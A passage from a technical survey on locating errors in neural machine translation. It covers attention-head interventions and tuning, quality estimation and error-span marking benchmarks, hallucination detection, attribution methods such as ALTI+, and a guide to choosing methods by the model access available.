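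Other heads had conspicuous attention maps but no measurable influence. When EuroLLM 1.7B is about to write the translated pronoun, head 14-9 attends strongly to the source pronoun in all four target languages. (The weight falls on the position that predicts "it", so the column is labeled with the preceding word.) Maka and colleagues set this attention to values from 0.01 to 0.99, and accuracy did not change significantly at any of them, although anyone looking for the cause of a wrong pronoun would probably suspect this head.

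They suspect that other heads have the same function, such as 15-9, which attends to the source pronoun one position later, but they did not test this. Another possibility is that, as in Opus-MT, the link to the English pronoun carries little information about gender.

### Tuning single heads

Maka and colleagues then retrained four promising head-relation pairs in EuroLLM 1.7B, with nearly the same method they had used for Opus-MT. Training on 13,640 German examples from ctxPro took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card. Before tuning, the model had an accuracy of 83.14% on ContraPro with one earlier sentence as context, and a BLEU score of 21.41. The gains in the table are in percentage points.

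| Head | The translated pronoun attends to | Gain with weight forced to 0.99 | Gain after tuning | BLEU after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19-4 | The translated noun, as input | 2.84 | 2.72 | 21.33 |
| 18-6 | The translated noun, as input | 3.00 | 2.25 | 21.19 |
| 18-6 | The translated noun, as predicted | 2.64 | 1.95 | 20.90 |
| 21-15 | The source pronoun, as input | 3.58 | 1.00 | 21.39 |

Tuning head 19-4 preserved almost all of the gain from forcing its attention and removed about 16% of the model's errors. Head 21-15 had the largest gain when the researchers forced its attention, but kept only 28% of that gain after tuning. The forced gain is therefore a poor guide to which head to retrain, and trying several candidates requires few resources. Maka and colleagues don't explain why 21-15 kept so little of its gain. In Opus-MT, a cross-attention head with a similar link to the source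 pronoun had kept most of its gain.

They describe general translation quality as stable. COMET hardly changed, but BLEU fell by half a point in one of the two versions with head 18-6. This head serves several functions, which might explain the loss, but four results are too few to tell.

### Larger models and other gaps

All these studies used models that are small by current standards. Maka and colleagues compared their ranking with a full set of tests only in models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, and they tested only some of the links in EuroLLM 9B. Zhang and colleagues used models of up to 13 billion parameters. Lasnier and colleagues included a model with 27 billion, but they examined it only on translation between English and French. It is unknown whether the same methods would find a few decisive heads in models many times larger.

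Within this range, the smallest Gemma and Qwen models had more heads involved in translation, and restoring some of them made the right token less likely. These negative effects largely disappeared as the models grew, leaving a few heads with strong positive effects. The trend is encouraging, but larger models may have more heads that can replace one another, and tests of single heads would miss them.

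The searches also require a model that can do the task. Lasnier and colleagues searched the Qwen models for heads that translate into Swahili, which these models write poorly, and almost none stood out. Someone looking for translation errors is often most interested in languages like this, because the model makes the most errors in them.

Maka and colleagues used only a contrastive test to measure how tuning affected pronouns, so their result calls for the same caution as the repair of Opus-MT. Neither they nor Lasnier and colleagues studied models that write out their reasoning before translating. In those models, a wrong choice could come from the written reasoning.

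Testing every head-relation pair in a larger model takes too much compute, but a random sample can show whether the ranking misses much. If an inspector tests 200 randomly chosen low-ranked pairs and none improves accuracy, the inspector can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the low-ranked pairs would. In a model with 50,000 pairs, the ranking could still miss more than 700 pairs that would improve accuracy.

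## How attention inspection compares with other ways of locating errors

An analyst can often try a program that scores translations, a language model that marks wrong words, or an automated search over the heads before opening an attention map. Which of these works better than a map depends on whether the analyst is looking for the faulty sentence, the faulty word or the responsible part of the model. It also depends on whether maps help people find more errors, and user studies of attention tools provide little evidence about that.

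### What users reported

Munz and colleagues asked 11 volunteers from their university to try an early version of NMTVis. Six were experts on visualization and five on language processing. The prototype used a recurrent model, so there were no separate heads to inspect. After a short introduction, the participants explored the system for as long as they liked, with a German Wikipedia article on autonomous driving as the text. They then rated each view from 1 to 7:

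| View | Effectiveness | Clarity of the display | Ease of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality scores for all sentences | 5.9 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Attention | 5.6 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Beam search | 5.6 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Domain-specific terms | 4.4 | 6.5 | 6.3 |

These ratings don't show how many errors anyone found. The view for domain-specific terms received the lowest rating for effectiveness, yet in the paper's case study it exposed the 29 mistranslations of "MÜ". The attention view's rating is not clearly different from that of the quality scores, because with 11 participants its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.1 to 6.1. The paper reports only one comment on the attention view, that it showed how sentence structure differs between languages, which has little to do with errors.

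Munz and colleagues left a comparison with manual translation to future work. A more informative study would give two groups of analysts the same faulty translations, with causes known only to the researchers, and show the attention maps to just one group. It would then record how many causes each group identifies correctly and how long it takes.

Yeh and colleagues interviewed four doctoral students and a professor before building AttentionViz. All five wanted to understand what individual heads do, and four hoped to spot anomalies. Three wanted to compare heads, partly to find heads a model could do without. One described visualization as a way to form hypotheses, the first step in their research.

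After building the tool, Yeh and colleagues interviewed two of the five experts again, along with two new ones. One doubted that the two-dimensional plots were trustworthy, and another worried that showing every head would overwhelm users. Two suggested adapting the tool to trace causes through the model, so even people who liked the pictures wanted a way to test what they saw.

### Finding the faulty sentence

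A trained quality estimator takes the source and the translation and predicts the score a human would give. It needs no access to the translation model. COMETKiwi, for example, is a multilingual language model fine-tuned on human ratings. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) converted the language model Gemma 3 into an encoder and added a final layer that outputs a score. A general-purpose language model can also rate a translation when prompted to do so.

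The WMT conference compares automated translation evaluation systems every year. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that prompted language models were best at ranking whole translation systems but did worse on single segments (sentences or short passages). The top measures for segments were simpler ones that compare the output with a human translation, which an analyst rarely has for new text.

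They also tested how well each system recognises catastrophic translations, which a human annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. The table shows F1 in percent for translation from English into six languages. "Source only" is a control that is not given the translation.

| Rater | Egyptian Arabic | Serbian | Bhojpuri | Icelandic | Estonian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 98 | 86 | 78 | 46 | 24 | 13 |
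| Claude 4 | 77 | 73 | 61 | 49 | 19 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 74 | 39 | 54 | 23 | 15 |
| COMETKiwi | 84 | 55 | 58 | 41 | 14 | 13 |
| Source only | 76 | 8 | 18 | 26 | 14 | 13 |

Claude 4's F1 of 77% in the Arabic column is probably little better than it would get by flagging every translation as catastrophic. If 61% of the translations were catastrophic, a rule that flagged every translation would reach an F1 of 76%. The control's score, which many other raters share, suggests that this is roughly what happened. The figures are also somewhat optimistic because Lavie and colleagues used the human scores to choose the best threshold for each rater.

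The humans had their clearest advantage in Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian. Some systems wrote standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, mixed other languages into Bhojpuri, or wrote Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. Simple software can catch the Serbian error by checking the alphabet. In Icelandic and Russian, the two language models did slightly better than the second human, although there was little agreement on which Russian translations were catastrophic.

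Test sets built to expose faults in quality estimators revealed systematic gender bias, so a contrastive test set is a safer way to find wrong pronouns. Some developers also tune their translation systems to score well on a particular metric, which can make that metric less reliable for judging those systems. Lavie and colleagues found that the metrics most likely to have been used for tuning agreed better with human judgments after the researchers excluded the systems that were probably tuned. An analyst should therefore use an estimator that played no part in training the model.

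Attention-based scores are weaker than the alternatives. The network that Yankovskaya and Fishel trained on complete cross-attention maps reached only a moderate correlation with human ratings, though about 2,000 labelled examples were enough for a similar correlation with editing effort. The method requires little extra computation for someone who already runs the translation model.

The language models in the WMT 2025 comparison are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. The next edition, scheduled for October 2026 (WMT, 2026), adds a task in which systems identify segments without errors. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an entry that does this by asking GPT-4.1 mini to list errors in three passes, merging the lists, and marking a segment as error-free if no errors remain. A reliable system of this kind would leave fewer sentences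 for someone to read.

### Internal and external signs of hallucination

Hallucinations should be the easiest errors to detect from internal signals, because a model should make little use of the source when it produces a translation detached from it. In 2023, Dale and colleagues compared internal and external detectors on the German-English translations that Guerreiro and colleagues had annotated. Their internal detector, which measured how much the source contributed to each prediction, found the most severe hallucinations more accurately than earlier methods did. Using a separate multilingual model to compare the meanings of the source and the translation improved the results further. The optimal-transport detector, which uses attention alone, did worse than such a comparison and was less reliable across languages than the translation model's output probabilities.

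External detectors still locate errors poorly in languages with little training data. In the WMT 2025 translations from English into Maasai, annotators often marked the whole segment as wrong, frequently because the text was hallucinated. A second human marking the wrong characters reached an F1 of 93%, while the best system among the baselines and main entries reached 35%. A model trained on little Maasai text is poor at both translating the language and checking translations into it. An analyst working with such a language has good reason to combine external scores with output probabilities.

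### Finding the faulty word

Unlike scoring, error-span marking shows which part of the translation is wrong. XCOMET, a trained encoder, labels each token as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. Language models instead quote the wrong text, which can be ambiguous when a word such as "the" appears several times in the sentence. GemSpanEval, the second system by Juraska and colleagues, solves this by adding neighbouring words until the quoted text is unique. The WMT 2025 entry AIP inserts numbered tags into the translation, and it can mark an omission with a tag that encloses no text.

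Lavie and colleagues compared the characters each system marked with those a human marked, giving half credit if only the severity was wrong. The table shows percentages averaged over the language pairs. Precision is the share of marked characters that were errors, and recall is the share of errors that a system marked.

| Rater | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemSpanEval | 27.7 | 10.9 | 13.5 |
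| XCOMET-XXL | 21.0 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| AIP | 9.8 | 20.2 | 11.6 |
| Second human | 47.0 | 48.3 | 47.5 |

The second human's average covers 14 of the 16 pairs, and it is high partly because of Arabic, Bhojpuri, Serbian and Maasai, where whole translations were often wrong and there was little doubt about what to mark. Over the other ten pairs, the second human averages about 27% and GemSpanEval about 10%. For Japanese, the second human scored only 12% and AIP 10%. Some of the gap between people and machines therefore comes from disagreement about where an error begins and ends.

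Other comparisons found a smaller gap between language models and human annotators. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the F1 for overlapping spans on older WMT data was 0.51 between two rounds of human annotation and 0.39 to 0.44 between language models and humans. Human annotations may also be incomplete. The official WMT annotations contained only 21% of the errors that annotators marked under a new procedure introduced in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2025). A span that looks like a false alarm may be an error that the first annotator missed, so it is worth reading before discarding.

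Someone with access to the translation model can also use its internal signals. In the tests by Sarti and colleagues, attention entropy was barely better than chance, but two other methods did much better. Monte Carlo dropout runs the model ten times while randomly switching off some of its units, and measures how much the improbability of each word varies. The other method adds up XCOMET's probabilities of a minor, a major and a critical error instead of using its final labels. The table gives average precision, as in the earlier comparison of the same three models.

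| Signal | mBART-50 | NLLB 3.3B | Aya23-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy, mean of all heads | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Entropy of the output probabilities | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Variation under dropout | 0.47 | 0.26 | – |
| XCOMET-XXL, labels only | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| XCOMET-XXL, added probabilities | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

With its ordinary labels, XCOMET did no better than the translation model's own uncertainty. On the English-Italian translations, its two versions marked only 26% to 32% of the wrong tokens, although 51% to 60% of the tokens they marked were wrong. With the probabilities, an analyst can lower the threshold to catch more errors, but this also produces more false alarms. High precision may be preferable for collecting examples of one type of error, because missing a case is less of a problem than having to read many correct sentences.

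Correctly marking a pronoun as wrong doesn't show where the noun it refers to is. The FACET entry leaves some consistency errors out of its list of spans because they involve words in different places, which no single position describes. An analyst needs attention maps or an attribution method to connect a wrong word with the words that led to it.

### Tracing a word through the whole network

An attention map shows one step of the computation in one head, whereas attribution methods estimate how much each input token affected a prediction through all the layers. Some of these methods also account for the feed-forward networks.

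Gradient saliency measures how strongly the probability of the predicted word responds to a tiny change in each token's input vector. The response can vary erratically from one point to the next, so *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* averages it over several noisy copies of the input. For a target-prefix token $y_i$ and a predicted token $y_t$, the score is

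$$\psi(y_i,y_t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left\|\nabla_{y_i}P\left(y_t\mid \hat{y}^{\,n}_{<t},x\right)\right\|$$

where $x$ is the source and $\hat{y}^{\,n}_{<t}$ is the $n$-th copy of the prefix with noise added. When the model in that study wrote the surname "Burtone" in three pieces, the first piece, "bur", had a high saliency for the second, "t". Cross-attention could not have shown this link, because it covers only the source. The same calculation works for source tokens.

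As when ranking heads, the gradient of the difference between the scores of the right and wrong words is usually more useful than the gradient for one word alone, because it discounts tokens that make both "Sie" and "Es" more likely.

ALTI+ (Ferrando et al., 2022) estimates each token's share of an attention layer's output from how close the token's transformed vector is to that output. A long vector that points in the wrong direction therefore gets a small share, unlike in a norm-weighted map. The method also counts the information that bypasses attention through the residual connection. It then multiplies the shares across layers to trace contributions back to the original tokens.

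Suppose that a model has read "I bought a lamp. It was expensive." and is about to write "Sie". In a simplified model with one encoder layer and one decoder layer, the prediction takes a share of 0.5 from the encoder's vector for "it", 0.1 from its vector for "lamp" and 0.4 from the target prefix. The vector for "it" itself consists of 0.6 from "it" and 0.4 from "lamp", while the vector for "lamp" comes entirely from "lamp". The total share of "lamp" is

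$$0.5\times 0.4+0.1\times 1.0=0.30$$

The other source word, "it", also has a share of 0.30. An analyst who looked only at the decoder would think that the noun hardly mattered. A low weight in a cross-attention map is most misleading in cases like this, and whole-network attribution corrects the mistake.

Attribution also has limits. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and ALTI+ doesn't follow what the feed-forward networks do to the information inside a vector, so "lamp" could contribute 0.30 without passing on its gender. ALTI+ also combines the heads of a layer, so it can show that information from "lamp" reached the pronoun but not which head carried it. Attribution results need to be tested by removing or replacing the noun, just as attention maps do.

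### Finding the responsible component

The pronoun studies showed that an automated search ranks heads better than looking at their maps does. But a search tests only what someone has specified in advance. It needs examples with a known right and wrong word, and usually a link to test, such as the one from pronoun to noun. If the error has a different cause, the search still returns a ranking. Looking at a few maps beforehand can suggest which links to include. Afterwards, the maps of the highest-ranked heads show whether each one attends to the expected word, such as "Lampe", or to a neighbour, such as the article "eine".

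Browsing can also turn up patterns that nobody was searching for, although explaining them may require other methods. Yeh and colleagues noticed that in many GPT-2 heads, the queries and keys had very different lengths. The experts they interviewed couldn't explain this, but later research linked runaway lengths to unstable training. In the image model ViT, they saw a head in which every image patch attended only to itself. They then found a correlation of 0.94 between the matrices that produce the head's queries and keys, which confirmed that the two were nearly redundant.

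In translation, the most useful accidental discoveries are often faults in the text or the data. A map has one column for each source token, so it can reveal that:

- the source ends early because the software cut it off at a length limit, which would explain a missing last clause;
- an invisible character has split a common word into unfamiliar pieces;
- the code for the target language is missing or wrong;
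- a clean diagonal links identical words, which means that the model copied the source.

A printed list of tokens would reveal the first three just as well and take less time to produce. The attention map is useful because it shows those tokens to someone who wouldn't otherwise have looked at them. The map can also reveal faulty training pairs, as it did for Bérard and colleagues. A search over heads could have identified the heads involved without leading anyone to the training data.

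### Choosing a method by the access available

A user of a commercial translation service can usually see only the output, not the attention weights. Quality estimation and span marking can find candidate errors, but someone who knows both languages has to confirm them. The user can also test what triggers an error by changing one thing in the source at a time, such as swapping "her" for "his", moving the noun closer to the pronoun, or splitting a long sentence. These tests can show that distance matters, for example, but not which component fails.

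Marking the errors doesn't guarantee a better correction. In another part of the WMT 2025 task, Lavie and colleagues had Gemma 3 correct translations using XCOMET's scores and marked errors. On average, the COMET score stayed the same, as it did when Gemma translated from scratch. The best entry used a quality score to choose among several language models, then had the chosen one translate again. It raised the COMET score by 0.020. For a single document, retranslating with a stronger model may be quicker than diagnosing the errors.

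With access to the model's weights, an analyst can get output probabilities with almost no extra computation, and these are the first internal signal to try for finding faulty sentences and words. If the error involves a link between words, gradient saliency or ALTI+ can show whether the relevant word had any influence. Inseq, the open-source library Sarti and colleagues used to calculate their internal signals, also offers attribution methods. If the word had no influence, the next step is to search the heads and then run the causal tests. In a small model such as Opus-MT, the analyst can test every head without ranking them first. Attention maps are most useful at the beginning, for a handful of sentences, and at the end, for the few heads that passed the tests.

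An investigator who has the weights and the means to retrain the model should check the training data before the heads, because copied sentences, misaligned pairs and rare word senses can cause errors that no change to a head would fix. If the data look sound and one head has a clear effect, retraining that head is a small enough job to try alongside adding more examples. Both resulting models should then translate the reserved sentences and some ordinary text.

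| Task | Only the output | The weights as well |
|---|---|---|
| Find the faulty sentence | Quality estimation; checks for language, length and repetition | Output probabilities; contrastive test sets |
| Find the faulty word | Span marking, confirmed by a reader | Output entropy, or variation under dropout |
| Find the words that influenced it | Changing one source word at a time | Gradient saliency or ALTI+; attention maps for single heads |
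| Find the responsible component | Not possible | Automated search, then causal tests; maps to suggest and interpret candidates |
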